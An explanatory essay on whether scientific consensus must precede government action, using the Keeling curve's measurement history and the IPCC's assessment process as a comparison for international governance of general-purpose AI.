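# Scientific consensus institutions and action on warnings: the IPCC, the Keeling curve and AI

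## What does it mean to say that consensus must come before action?

Scientists sometimes detect a danger years before it does its worst harm, and governments then have to decide how far to act on the warning. Climate change is the best-known case. In 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The rise shown by his measurements, plotted as the Keeling curve, became one of the most widely accepted facts in the climate debate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was established thirty years after the measurements began. Its member governments, now 195, commission and approve assessments that scientists write.

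General-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, has no equivalent pair. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews dangers that include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the loss of human control over the systems. Experts disagree about how likely or how near the worst of these are. Tests of what AI can do go out of date quickly, and the international panels that assess AI are new.

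In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) argue that scientists do not yet agree on what AI is or what effects it can have, and that rules made without such agreement are liable to be scrapped and rewritten. The policy researchers Pouget and Dennis, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, call shared scientific understanding a "precondition for progress" on climate change and biodiversity. The strongest version of the claim is that climate policy had a trusted measurement, the Keeling curve, and a trusted panel, the IPCC, that AI has neither in the same form, and that warnings about AI may therefore go unheeded even if there is time to act on them.

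That time, the warning time, runs from the first credible sign of a danger to the point after which preventing it is impossible or costs far more. A society can let a long warning time run out or act in time during a short one, so the length of the warning time and how people use it need separate explanations. The claim that consensus must come before action concerns how people use the time.

A monitoring record, such as Keeling's, is a long series of measurements of one quantity, made so that early and late values are comparable. A scientific assessment is a structured review for decision-makers in which experts judge what existing research shows, how certain the findings are and where they conflict. A consensus institution, such as the IPCC, is a standing body that produces such assessments and that governments or the public recognise as speaking for the field. A committee that disbands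 after one report is not a consensus institution, even if the report is good.

### Agreement, certification and public knowledge

"There is a consensus" can mean that scientists agree, that a recognised body has certified their agreement, or that people outside the field know about it. Often only some of these are true. Velasco and colleagues describe how decades of studies in toxicology, epidemiology and agricultural science converged on the finding that approved genetically modified crops carried no greater health risk than conventional ones, and how the World Health Organization and national academies endorsed it. Fierce public controversy still continued through the 1990s and 2000s. Better publicity might not have ended it. Sarewitz's *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) reports surveys in which majorities in many European countries said they would refuse modified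 food even if they knew it to be safe, cheaper and better for the environment. Their objections had more to do with multinational companies, secretive decisions and the future of European farming.

The audience therefore affects what a certifying body has to achieve. The US National Academies observed in a report on global change assessments that a panel may need credibility only with scientists if its sole purpose is agreement among them. Once the result has political consequences, the panel must also satisfy people whose real concern is the policy that might follow.

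Public knowledge may also help rival states act. A government that privately accepts a finding can still hold back if it expects its rivals to dispute the finding and leave it to bear the costs alone. Disputing a finding is harder after all the states have publicly approved a text that includes it, even if the text contains no new science.

### Four versions of the claim

Testing the claim that consensus must come before action requires a fixed definition of "action". A fair test counts only steps that require a government to give something up, such as a binding rule, a large spending programme or a treaty obligation. If founding a research panel counted, the existence of any panel would be enough to show that it had succeeded.

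The strongest version of the claim is that governments do not act without scientific consensus. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. calls this way of thinking the "linear model". *Devaluing Science*, a review of his work in The New Atlantis, quotes a passage in which scientific agreement comes first, then political consensus, then policy. One clear case of costly action on a danger whose science was still in dispute would refute the claim. Sarewitz offers the comprehensive environmental laws that the United States enacted in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Knowledge of the environment was much poorer then, and he attributes the laws to a social and political consensus. A defender could reply that scientists already agreed on the essentials of dirty air and water, so anyone who uses such a case has to say beforehand how much agreement counts as consensus.

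The claim might instead mean that consensus is sufficient for action, so that governments act once scientists agree and a trusted body tells them so. Few people defend this view openly, but those who hope that the next, more certain report will end a political deadlock seem to assume it. The view would be false if governments formally accepted a finding and then did little for many years.

A weaker version of the claim is that consensus makes action more likely or faster. A single counterexample can't refute this version. Testing it requires comparing similar dangers, or similar countries, with and without a consensus. The claim fails if the comparison shows no difference, or if governments with a panel act more slowly because they fund research instead of policy. Such comparisons can easily mislead, because a government that already wants to act has a reason to set up a panel, and that willingness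 may explain both the panel and the policy.

Finally, consensus may be needed only for some kinds of action, above all for commitments among rival states that require large sacrifices. A government can ban a pollutant at home on its own judgement, but when it asks a rival to make an equal sacrifice, each side will suspect the other of inventing or exaggerating the danger. A treaty in which rivals accepted large sacrifices while the science was in open dispute would count strongly against this version. The distinction would also be pointless if domestic measures that require little sacrifice depended on consensus just as much. Under the necessity version, nearly all action on AI must wait for agreement, whereas under this one a government could regulate its own AI companies at once and would need consensus only for a treaty.

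### Expert networks and the interests of states

Haas (1992) argued in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal International Organization, that states often do not know what their interests are on technical problems. Many theories of international politics assume that they do. Officials who do not understand what is thinning the ozone layer cannot tell whether a ban on certain chemicals would help or hurt their country. They need someone to explain cause and effect, and whoever does so gains influence over what the state comes to want.

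Haas called these suppliers epistemic communities, by which he meant networks of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Their members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a common policy project. Scientific agreement alone does not make an epistemic community. In Haas's example, economists as a whole form a profession, while Keynesians who work for a particular set of policies may form an epistemic community. Such a community differs from an interest group because Haas expected its members to withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs.

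The experts' influence usually begins when a crisis, or a scientific report that reaches the news, persuades officials that their routines do not fit the problem. Officials then turn to the experts, who explain the likely results of different policies, rule some options out and help officials see who would win and lose. Some of the experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their ideas can outlast the crisis. The officials they have convinced then influence other governments, and national policies start to converge.

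This process does not strictly require a consensus institution, or a public that has heard of the experts. A small network of experts in the right offices may be enough. What they agree on need not be correct, since Haas said explicitly that epistemic communities provide consensual knowledge and do not necessarily generate truth. He also acknowledged that politicians may consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, to spread the blame if it fails, or to defend a decision to wait.

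Power also limits when experts can agree. In the special issue, G. John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War. Haas concluded from that study that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. This is a problem for the treaty version of the claim, because the bargains that require the largest sacrifices from rivals are seldom far from politics.

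The special issue covered seven expert groups, in fields from whaling to banking regulation. Its contributors compared policymakers in one country over time, and compared countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea had not developed much since the special issue and that most studies looked at groups of scientists in single cases. A single case can show how a network gained influence, but not how often equally well-informed networks failed to.

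### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) explain why governments use some expert reports and ignore others. They start with an imaginary case in which one scientist advises one decision maker. The advice is useless unless it is salient, meaning that it bears on a choice the decision maker faces. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the decision maker must also judge credibility, or which of them meets the standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. If there are several decision makers, each will also ask whether the process was legitimate, meaning that it was unbiased and took their own concerns into account.

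These qualities depend partly on the user's perception. Most users cannot check the science, so they judge credibility by who took part, how the work was done and whether the organisation has been right before. Salience depends on timing as well as subject. A farmer wants to know when the rains will come, but even an accurate forecast is of little use if it arrives after planting.

An assessment can fail because of a serious shortfall in one quality, even if it does well on the other two. The paper's example of missing salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s. It addressed questions that held little interest for its main intended audience, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, and they largely ignored it. The IPCC's founders gave priority to credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but representatives of developing countries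 soon objected that the panel had too few scientists and perspectives from their countries.

Letting officials help choose the questions makes the answers more useful to them, but it may make the science look political. Scientists can protect their credibility by keeping officials at a distance, but then they risk answering questions that nobody in government asked.

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a journal article from the same research programme, says that efforts to put science to use are "more likely to be effective" when they strengthen all three qualities at once. This supports the modest version of the claim, but not the idea that agreement is enough. The 2002 paper drew its cases from water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, where people need practical advice repeatedly. It is less clear whether the same holds for a global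 danger that may arrive only once. The theory is also hard to disprove, because Cash and colleagues say that thresholds exist and shift over time but don't say where they lie. After any disappointment, somebody can always find a quality that fell short. Testing the theory requires rating a panel on all three qualities before looking at what governments did.

### The objection that the dispute is about values

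Sarewitz and Pielke doubt that a lack of scientific agreement is usually what stops governments from acting. Sarewitz draws a comparison with the 2000 US presidential election, which depended on a single number, the difference between two candidates' votes in Florida. The certified margin was 537, and more than 175,000 ballots had gone uncounted because they appeared to show too many votes or none. In an unofficial newspaper recount of those ballots, either candidate could win, depending on the rule for a valid vote. Courts and politics settled the election in 36 days, and the country broadly accepted the outcome without agreeing on the true count. Sarewitz argues that a team of experts would have taken longer and convinced fewer people.

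Experts have even more to disagree about in environmental disputes. Nature is so complex that several sciences can describe it accurately in different ways, and each party can find sound facts that suit its values. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity". When David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported in 2001 that genes from modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties, specialists in genetic engineering attacked their laboratory technique. An ecologist who studied how genes move between plants acknowledged the flaws but still thought half of the paper was well supported. Each judged the work by what mattered in their own discipline, and Sarewitz suspects that experts' values often match their disciplines.

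Sarewitz also questions the usual idea that research reduces uncertainty and a decision follows. He argues that as the stakes rise, more people search the evidence for flaws, and uncertainty grows. In 2002 the US government moved ahead with plans for a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, although uncertainty about the site had increased in the preceding years. In his account, the change was that a party sympathetic to the nuclear industry now controlled the decision. He concludes that people must argue out their values through politics before science can do much to help.

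Pielke's book *The Honest Broker* (2007) explains where this objection applies. If people in a hall hear that a tornado is approaching, they all want to survive, so good information about its path nearly settles what they should do. The same people debating abortion would not reach agreement by learning more biology. According to a review in *American Scientist*, Pielke holds that people can still reach robust agreements about value conflicts without any new science.

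Research can become a substitute for action. In *Wanted*, a 2003 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke and Sarewitz wrote that the United States had spent more than $20 billion on its global change research programme in 13 years, on the promise that better knowledge would make effective policy possible. Supporters and opponents of emission cuts both backed the programme, each expecting the results to favour their side, and both found material they could use. Pielke and Sarewitz accepted that the science already justified action, but they thought more precise forecasts would not settle which action to take.

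The objection is strong against the idea that consensus is sufficient for action, and it considerably weakens the idea that consensus is necessary. It has less force elsewhere. Sarewitz grants that some problems, including climate change, come to public attention only because of research. Nearly all his examples are famous controversies, so they leave out questions that evidence settled quietly. The Florida dispute ended because both sides accepted a court's authority. Rival states seldom have such a court, so a scientific account they have approved together could play a larger role between them.

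Starting from shared goals has not proved easy either. In 2000 Pielke and Sarewitz proposed building climate policy around protecting people from floods and storms, which they expected to appeal to both sides. Pielke (2025), in *Breaking the Global Warming Gridlock*, still defends the analysis but agrees with Sarewitz that they were politically naive. Both American parties found climate too useful as a wedge issue to give up, even for a widely shared goal.

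## What did the Keeling curve establish, and what did it leave open?

In the early 1950s nobody knew whether carbon dioxide was building up in the air. Scientists had speculated since the nineteenth century that burning coal might raise the level and warm the lower atmosphere, but the published readings disagreed too much to reveal a trend. They ranged from under 200 parts per million (ppm) near the North Pole to over 350 near the equator. After a conference in Stockholm in 1954, Scandinavian institutions set up 15 measuring stations, but their results also varied widely between places and days. Most researchers concluded that the concentration really varied that much and that only a large network could detect a global change.

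Keeling, then a young researcher at the California Institute of Technology, suspected the measurement methods instead. From 1955 he collected air in glass flasks, froze out the carbon dioxide with liquid nitrogen and measured its pressure with a mercury manometer. He kept finding about 315 ppm on mountains, on beaches and over the open ocean. In his 1978 history, *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory*, Keeling recalled that earlier chemists had trusted their own technique and "ascribed the scatter to the atmosphere itself".

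Better instruments ended the disagreement within a few years, which does not fit Sarewitz's argument that more research tends to widen a dispute. The episode does fit his view that uncertainty grows with the stakes, because in the 1950s hardly anyone outside geochemistry had a reason to care about the answer.

### How the measurement works

Keeling's manometer took more than an hour to measure each sample, which was too slow for a continuous record. In 1956 he suggested to Harry Wexler, the director of research at the US Weather Bureau, that an infrared gas analyser be used instead. Industry used these machines to monitor its processes, but the manufacturer did not claim that the analyser was accurate enough for Keeling's purpose and could not lend him one to test. Wexler listened to him for fifteen minutes and decided to push for the funding.

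*How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) describes how the later version of this instrument worked at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that now runs the observatory. A pump pushes air through a small cell with a window at each end. Infrared light enters through one window, and a detector behind the other measures how much gets through. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, so the detector receives less light when the air contains more carbon dioxide.

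The detector produced a voltage, which the operators converted to a concentration using reference gases, cylinders of dry air with a known amount of carbon dioxide. Every hour the system shut out the outside air and ran three reference gases through the cell for five minutes each. In one example, their concentrations were 370.50, 379.93 and 389.72 ppm. A curve fitted through the three voltages then gave the concentration for any other voltage in that range. Any drift in the detector also changed its response to the reference gases, so the next calibration corrected for it. Every 25 hours the system also measured a "target gas" of known concentration as though it were unknown, and a wrong result exposed a faulty reference cylinder.

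The air has to be dry because water vapour dilutes the other gases. Adding 3% water vapour to dry air with 372 ppm of carbon dioxide would lower the concentration to 360.8 ppm. That false drop of 11 ppm is as large as fifteen years of real increase at the rate of the late 1950s.

Mauna Loa suits the purpose because the observatory stands at 3,400 metres on miles of bare lava, in the middle of the Pacific. The air that reaches it has usually mixed for days and represents much of the Northern Hemisphere. Local disturbances still occur because volcanic vents give off carbon dioxide and daytime winds carry up air from which plants lower on the island have removed some of the gas. Keeling (1960), in *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere*, found such disturbances in about half of the records. He used only periods when the wind blew downslope or strongly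 from the side and the concentration held nearly steady for several hours.

NOAA now uses written rules to set aside an hour if the readings within it vary too much, or if its average differs from the previous hour's by more than 0.25 ppm and the neighbouring hours do not support the change. It also sets aside the hours between 11 a.m. and 7 p.m., when upslope winds are most likely to affect the readings. In 2014, only 3,323 of the year's 8,760 hours (37.9%) passed.

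Most of the data are discarded, but the rejected hours stay in the public files, each with a code for the reason, so others can check whether the selection determined the result. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, where Keeling worked from 1956, still runs its own analyser on Mauna Loa, with its own reference gases and selection rules. According to Tans and Thoning's *How CO2 is Measured*, an updated account from 2020, the monthly averages of the two programmes differed by only 0.07 ppm on average between 1974 and 2019. Measurements at the South Pole, far from any vegetation, have also shown the rise from the start.

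Comparing CO2 readings from 1958 with today's requires a reference standard that outlasts the instruments. NOAA's standard is a set of 15 primary cylinders of gas. About every year and a half, its staff determine the CO2 content of these cylinders from pressure, volume and temperature, the principle Keeling used with his flasks. They use the primary cylinders as little as possible, to calibrate secondary ones, which in turn calibrate the cylinders that go to Hawaii. Those cylinders come back for a second check when about a fifth of the gas remains. If one has drifted, the staff can recalculate the affected readings from the instrument's stored voltages. In the 1970s Keeling's group also corrected its early data, for an optical effect in the analyser, and restated them on a common scale. NOAA's readings are tied to its primary cylinders, so the series could continue without a break when it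 replaced its infrared analyser with a laser instrument in April 2019.

### Why two years were enough

The first measurements were part of the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month programme of worldwide research that began in 1957. Its planners did not expect to see carbon dioxide rise in so short a time. Roger Revelle, the director of Scripps, hoped at best for a reliable baseline that somebody could check again 10 or 20 years later.

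The analyser began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in March 1958. The concentration rose in April and May, power failures then stopped the machine for several weeks, and in July the level was below that of March. Keeling feared that the concentration would prove "hopelessly erratic". By the following year he could see a regular cycle, and the second year repeated the first almost exactly. Plants in the Northern Hemisphere take up carbon dioxide as they grow in summer and release it in winter, so the level peaks in May and falls until autumn.

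In Keeling's 1960 table, the Mauna Loa average fell from about 315.3 ppm in late spring 1959 to 310.5 ppm in the autumn, a seasonal swing of nearly 5 ppm. The underlying rise, which he later calculated from measurements on the American west coast between 1955 and 1962, was about 0.7 ppm a year. Comparing May with October would therefore show a fall equal to almost seven years of increase. Because the seasonal cycle was regular, comparing one May with the next removes the swing and leaves the underlying rise.

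If each monthly figure can be wrong by 0.2 ppm, roughly the accuracy that NOAA states for its modern measurements, the difference between two Mays can be wrong by at most 0.4 ppm. The real rise is larger than that, at 0.7 ppm after one year and 1.4 ppm after two. Even if the 1958 instrument was only half as accurate, the two-year rise would still exceed the possible error of 0.8 ppm. The same comparison can be made for every other month. With a method that could be wrong by 10 ppm either way, this test would have taken almost thirty years.

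In 1960 Keeling reported that wherever his data covered more than a year, the average carbon dioxide concentration was higher in the second year than in the first. He put the increase at about 1.3 ppm a year at the South Pole, where he had the longest record, and between 0.5 and 1.2 ppm over the northern Pacific. The South Pole figure was close to the 1.4 ppm expected if all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stayed in the air. Keeling warned against concluding that the oceans absorbed nothing, because a small change in the seasonal cycle could have hidden their effect. He was right to be cautious, since by early 1962 the longer record indicated that only about half of the fossil-fuel carbon dioxide was staying in the air.

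Two years of data therefore established the direction of the change in atmospheric CO2 but not its size. Even with a decade of data, projecting the latest trend forward could be misleading. Keeling et al. (1976) reported that the annual average CO2 concentration had risen by 3.4% between 1959 and 1971, but that growth had slowed in the mid-1960s and then picked up.

Revelle had preferred large surveys of the air and ocean every decade or so to continuous measurement at one place. According to the Scripps CO2 Program's *Keeling Curve Lessons*, with only a handful of points spread over decades, people could reasonably have asked whether the later measurements were better than the earlier ones, or whether the rise was a random fluctuation. Mongabay's *Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve* (2008) reports a similar point from Keeling's son Ralph, who now directs the Scripps measurements.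 He said that convincing evidence would have taken decades if scientists had measured carbon dioxide only as often as they surveyed the circulation of the North Atlantic.

The carbon dioxide level is now about 50% above its pre-industrial level of roughly 280 ppm. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reports that in May 2026, the seasonal peak, Scripps measured an average of 432.00 ppm and NOAA 432.3. Both figures were 1.8 ppm higher than a year earlier, about two and a half times the early rate of increase. The yearly increase also depends on the weather. The Met Office's *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2027* predicts that an exceptional El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, will push the rise towards record levels.

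### What the curve could not show

A record of carbon dioxide levels alone does not identify where the extra gas comes from, so scientists had to compare the Keeling curve with statistics on fuel use. The Scripps programme found that the whole record, including its steepening, fits the simple assumption that 57% of fossil-fuel emissions stay in the air. Ralph Keeling added separate evidence by showing that oxygen in the atmosphere is falling, as it should if people are burning large amounts of fuel. The curve also begins well after industrialisation, so scientists had to determine the natural level from air trapped in polar ice. That air contained around 200 ppm of carbon dioxide in ice ages and 280 ppm in the warmer periods between them.

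The curve also doesn't measure temperature. Keeling wrote in 1978 that the rise in carbon dioxide was beyond question, and treated its danger as a separate issue on which many scientists had formed a view. To estimate the warming, he relied on a climate model that projected 4°C if carbon dioxide quadrupled and 6°C if it grew eightfold, or about 2°C per doubling. Another model could project a different amount of warming from the same carbon dioxide record.

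Predicting who would suffer required further research on rainfall, farming and sea level. Keeling mentioned possible shifts in agricultural zones and coastal flooding, but he took these from a National Academy of Sciences study. He also said that scientists did not yet know enough to determine how much of future emissions the oceans and plants would absorb.

Keeling's measurements could do even less to settle which remedy to choose. People who accepted every reading could still disagree about whether to burn less coal, build nuclear power stations or prepare for a warmer climate. Spencer Weart, a historian of climate science quoted in Mulvaney's History.com article, called Keeling's result the discovery of "the possibility of global warming".

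### From the first readings to government attention

In 1965 a panel of the US President's Science Advisory Committee, in a report on environmental pollution, recommended monitoring carbon dioxide "for at least the next several decades". The American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024), a history by Weart, says this high-level support secured only a bare minimum of funds for the next few years. Revelle led the panel's work on carbon dioxide. The remedy the panel discussed was to make the Earth reflect more sunlight, for instance by spreading bright particles over the oceans, and it did not propose burning less fuel.

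The curve attracted serious attention in the early 1970s and helped start a research programme on how carbon dioxide affects the climate. As environmental concern grew, the US government's budget for monitoring climatic change doubled twice between 1971 and 1975. In 1977 David Slade, an official at the federal energy research agency, set up a study group on the effects of carbon dioxide. Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear power advocate, led the group and became a strong supporter of the research. Slade's budget had doubled three times by 1980.

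Ronald Reagan's administration then planned to end the Department of Energy's funding for carbon dioxide monitoring. In March 1981 Representative Al Gore held a congressional hearing at which Revelle and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider testified. Press coverage of the hearing embarrassed the administration, and the monitoring survived, although the rest of Slade's programme did not.

None of these decisions was costly enough to count as action. The US government funded research and debated whether to fund more. The first significant intergovernmental response, the founding of the IPCC, came only in 1988.

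The three-decade delay is strong evidence that a trusted measurement is not enough to bring about action. It is weaker evidence that governments ignored what they knew, because for much of that time scientists could not tell them how much warming to expect or when. A government that asked for more research in 1965 had a reasonable case.

It is also uncertain how much earlier the world learned of the rise in carbon dioxide because of Keeling. He thought the Scandinavian programme would probably have produced much more accurate data within a year or two of 1960, because the Swedish scientist Walter Bischof had begun using an infrared analyser and checking ground readings against measurements from aircraft. But Keeling thought a record as good as Mauna Loa's might have taken many more years, because the Scandinavians had no money for a remote station.

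The curve later became a public emblem, which may have been its greater political contribution. Weart called it "the central icon of the greenhouse effect". A reader can see that the line goes up every year without knowing any atmospheric physics. That helped make the rise in carbon dioxide common knowledge, but the arguments over climate policy moved on to questions that measuring carbon dioxide could not settle.

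### How often the record nearly ended

In November 1958, less than a year after the measurements began, the funds from the International Geophysical Year had almost run out, and the geochemist Hans Suess gave up about $10,000 of his research money to keep the measurements going. In 1963 Congress cut the science agencies' budgets. The Weather Bureau had to stop paying for research that did not serve forecasting, Keeling shut down the continuous analyser at the South Pole, and the staff on Mauna Loa heard that their station would probably close.

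The curve has a gap in early 1964, during this crisis. Keeling attributed the gap to disruptions under the threat of closure. The American Institute of Physics also describes a breakdown of the analyser that spring, which Keeling used to argue for a full-time technician. The US National Science Foundation eventually paid for the work to continue.

The foundation was an awkward sponsor because it looked for new discoveries, while a series of measurements like Keeling's becomes valuable through repetition. Its officials told Keeling they would not support "routine monitoring" indefinitely. One of them asked him to separate the programme's research from its routine work so that another agency could take over the routine work, but he did not reply. At one stage the programme had to promise two discoveries a year.

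NOAA took over the observatory in 1973 and began its own measurements there in May 1974. That gave officials a reason to stop paying Scripps. By early 1981 Keeling appeared to have no sponsors left, but the director of Scripps persuaded the Department of Energy to fund the work. Keeling defended the duplication, arguing that NOAA's programme might one day have problems of its own.

The programme's funding remained insecure even after the curve became famous. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* described another crisis in 2013. Ralph Keeling had received about $700,000 a year until the National Science Foundation withdrew, and had since kept the programme going on about half that by cutting staff. An online public appeal covered salaries until more money arrived.

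NOAA also faced threats in 2025. In March the government's cost-cutting unit, led by Elon Musk, recommended ending the lease on the Hilo office whose staff maintain the instruments on the mountain, according to Outlook Business' *Climate Watchers Fret Over Trump's Cut to Sciences*. The Trump administration then proposed a budget that would close the observatory and other greenhouse gas stations. When Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) reported on the plan in August, Congress had left NOAA's budget largely intact.

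In May 2026, *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) again described the observatory as facing cuts. Both programmes were still measuring, and on 5 July NOAA published an average of 431.44 ppm for June (NOAA, *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)*). The measurements continue from one budget to the next, with no long-term guarantee.

The programme costs little to run. Officials fought for decades over a cost that the American Institute of Physics puts at barely $200,000 a year. In 2025 Ralph Keeling told the San Diego Reader, in *Keepers of the curve*, that about $2 million would keep the programme running, out of a NOAA budget of some $6.5 billion. Even an inexpensive programme is at risk when no agency considers the work its own, and a single missed year leaves a permanent gap in the record because nobody can go back to measure it.

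### What made the record useful

The curve tracks one physical quantity, the number of carbon dioxide molecules per million molecules of dry air, so nobody has to decide how to weigh several indicators, as the makers of an index must. A part per million means the same in 2026 as it did in 1958, provided that the reference gases are sound. An unbroken series measured to that standard makes it hard to attribute the rise to a change of method.

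Outsiders can check the work because NOAA publishes hourly, daily and monthly averages. Anyone who distrusts the filtering can apply different rules to the hourly averages and see whether the trend changes. Lan, Mund and colleagues (2023) state in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Dry Air Mole Fractions* that the agency's flask measurements from around the world are free for anyone to use.

A second programme protects the record against mistakes and official silence. Harvey (2025) reported in *Atmospheric CO2 buildup broke another record in May* that when the monthly average passed 430 ppm for the first time in May 2025, NOAA posted the result on social media but did not issue its usual press release that morning. Scripps announced the figure publicly. The two programmes are less independent in their logistics than in their methods. Both work on the same mountain, and Scripps relies on NOAA to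 run the observatory (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), so closing it would endanger both programmes.

The Keeling curve measures carbon dioxide, which is also a direct cause of the harm. The gas absorbs infrared radiation, which weakens the beam inside the analyser and, in the atmosphere, warms the Earth's surface. Because carbon dioxide builds up before most of the warming arrives, the curve could provide an early warning. Counts of deaths or flooded homes would be closer to what people care about, but they would come much later, and deaths and floods have many causes besides carbon dioxide.

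Finally, the air does not react to being measured. A school can teach to the test and a factory can clean up for an inspection, but no government or company can prepare the atmosphere for a reading on Mauna Loa. The curve will rise more slowly only if the world emits less carbon dioxide or absorbs more of it.

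## How does the IPCC turn research into a text that governments accept?

The Keeling curve does not show how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide would cause. In July 1979 nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to estimate this for the US National Academy of Sciences. The more realistic climate models then gave between 2 and 3.5°C of warming if carbon dioxide doubled. Charney's group widened the range to allow for processes that the models handled poorly. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (National Research Council, 1979), put the most probable figure near 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way.

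The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* compared this estimate with the four decades that followed. Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa rose by about 21% and the Earth warmed by about 0.66°C, roughly what would be expected if doubling carbon dioxide caused 2.5°C of warming. This is only a rough check, because other gases added to the warming while air pollution and the slow response of the oceans reduced it. The IPCC still gave Charney's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013, and did not narrow the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C until 2021. Governments therefore had a usable estimate nine years before they founded the IPCC.

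### Why governments wanted a panel of their own

In 1985 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions brought climate scientists together at Villach in Austria. The scientists agreed that a rise in temperature "greater than any in man's history" would occur in the first half of the 21st century. They also urged researchers and policymakers to start working together on possible responses.

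Accounts differ on what was new at Villach. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a 1995 history by Hecht and Tirpak, two officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), points to the scientific finding that gases other than carbon dioxide were also trapping heat. This brought the equivalent of a carbon dioxide doubling forward to about 2030. Franz's *The Development of an International Agenda* emphasizes the group's new political conclusions, which stressed the urgency of action.

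After Villach, the three sponsors set up a small expert body, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, in July 1986. Each sponsor named two of its six members. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, writes that the group failed because it had no budget, no defined list of questions and no duty to report to any government. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who belonged to the group and had also served on Charney's, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". One observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations.

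A private foundation eventually paid for two workshops in 1987, where participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala doubts that the science could support such a general threshold then, or even ten years later. He adds that calling any amount of warming tolerable is a value judgement, which scientists are not specially qualified to make.

Meanwhile Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP and had just helped to negotiate a treaty on the ozone layer, wanted one for the climate. He wrote to urge the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, to act, but the American agencies could not agree on a reply. The Department of Energy dismissed the Villach report because "it was not prepared by government ...". Agrawala suspects professional rivalry, since the department was running its own assessment and competing for the same scientists. The White House considered the evidence too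 weak to justify expensive policies, while the EPA and the State Department favoured a treaty.

All the agencies could accept an international assessment led by governments. Hecht and Tirpak write that some saw it as a way to "buy time", and that others expected it to build agreement, as the scientific assessments of ozone had done. In their account, those who wanted delay miscalculated, because the IPCC's first report in 1990 set off the treaty negotiations.

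American officials also did not want Tolba to dominate climate policy as he had dominated ozone policy, so they proposed that UNEP share the new body with the WMO. Skodvin (2022), in *Origin and Design*, thinks the intergovernmental form probably appealed to them because it gave governments some control over any discussion of emission cuts.

Other countries had their own reasons. Any serious response to climate change would affect energy and land use, and so whole economies. The scientists at Villach came mostly from rich countries and spoke only for themselves. When the climate scientist Stephen Schneider asked Bolin whether yet another assessment was worth the effort, Bolin answered that many developing countries "simply don't trust assessments" in which their own scientists and policymakers had not taken part.

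The process that led to the IPCC began in 1986. The WMO's executive council asked for an intergovernmental assessment in 1987, and the panel first met in November 1988 with Bolin in the chair. Agrawala uses these dates to correct the common story that the hot American summer of 1988 and a conference in Toronto that June led to the panel.

He also asks whether governments needed the panel at all. He thinks the science of climate change in 1985 was at least as strong as the science of ozone, on which governments signed a convention that year. An influential group of governments already wanted the ozone treaty, but no such group existed for climate. If he is right, scientists had reached agreement before the IPCC existed, and the panel's job was to get governments to join that agreement.

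### From outline to approved summary

The scientists who write the IPCC's reports are unpaid volunteers. Three working groups divide the subject into the physical science, the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and mitigation, or ways to limit warming.

An assessment begins with a scoping meeting, where experts nominated by governments and observer organisations draft an outline of the chapters. The member governments then approve the outline in a plenary session, so they decide which questions the report will address before anyone starts writing it.

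Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors. The elected scientists who lead each working group choose among the nominees, looking for expertise and a balance of regions, of men and women, and of newcomers and veterans. Skodvin notes that a government may nominate people for reasons other than scientific merit. The sixth assessment (2015 to 2023) had more than 700 selected authors.

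The authors then write successive drafts. Anyone who can show relevant expertise may register to comment on the first draft. Experts and governments both comment on the second, which comes with an early version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text at the front of each report. Separate review editors check that the authors have dealt with every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and replies.

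Many more experts review an IPCC draft than the two or three referees a journal usually consults. In the first round of review for the 1995 impacts report, between 20 and 60 experts examined each draft chapter, according to Agrawala. The 2021 report on physical science received more than 78,000 comments.

In the last stage, government delegates approve the summary line by line with the leading authors in the room. The chair puts a sentence on the screen and asks for objections. If a delegate objects, the authors explain the evidence and may offer another wording, and a smaller group works separately on hard cases. The sentence passes when no government maintains its objection, so a determined government can get a true sentence weakened or removed. The authors can refuse any wording that contradicts their chapters, so a government should not be able to insert a false sentence.

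Delegates accept the long underlying chapters as a whole instead of editing them in this way. The authors then adjust the chapters where needed to match the approved summary.

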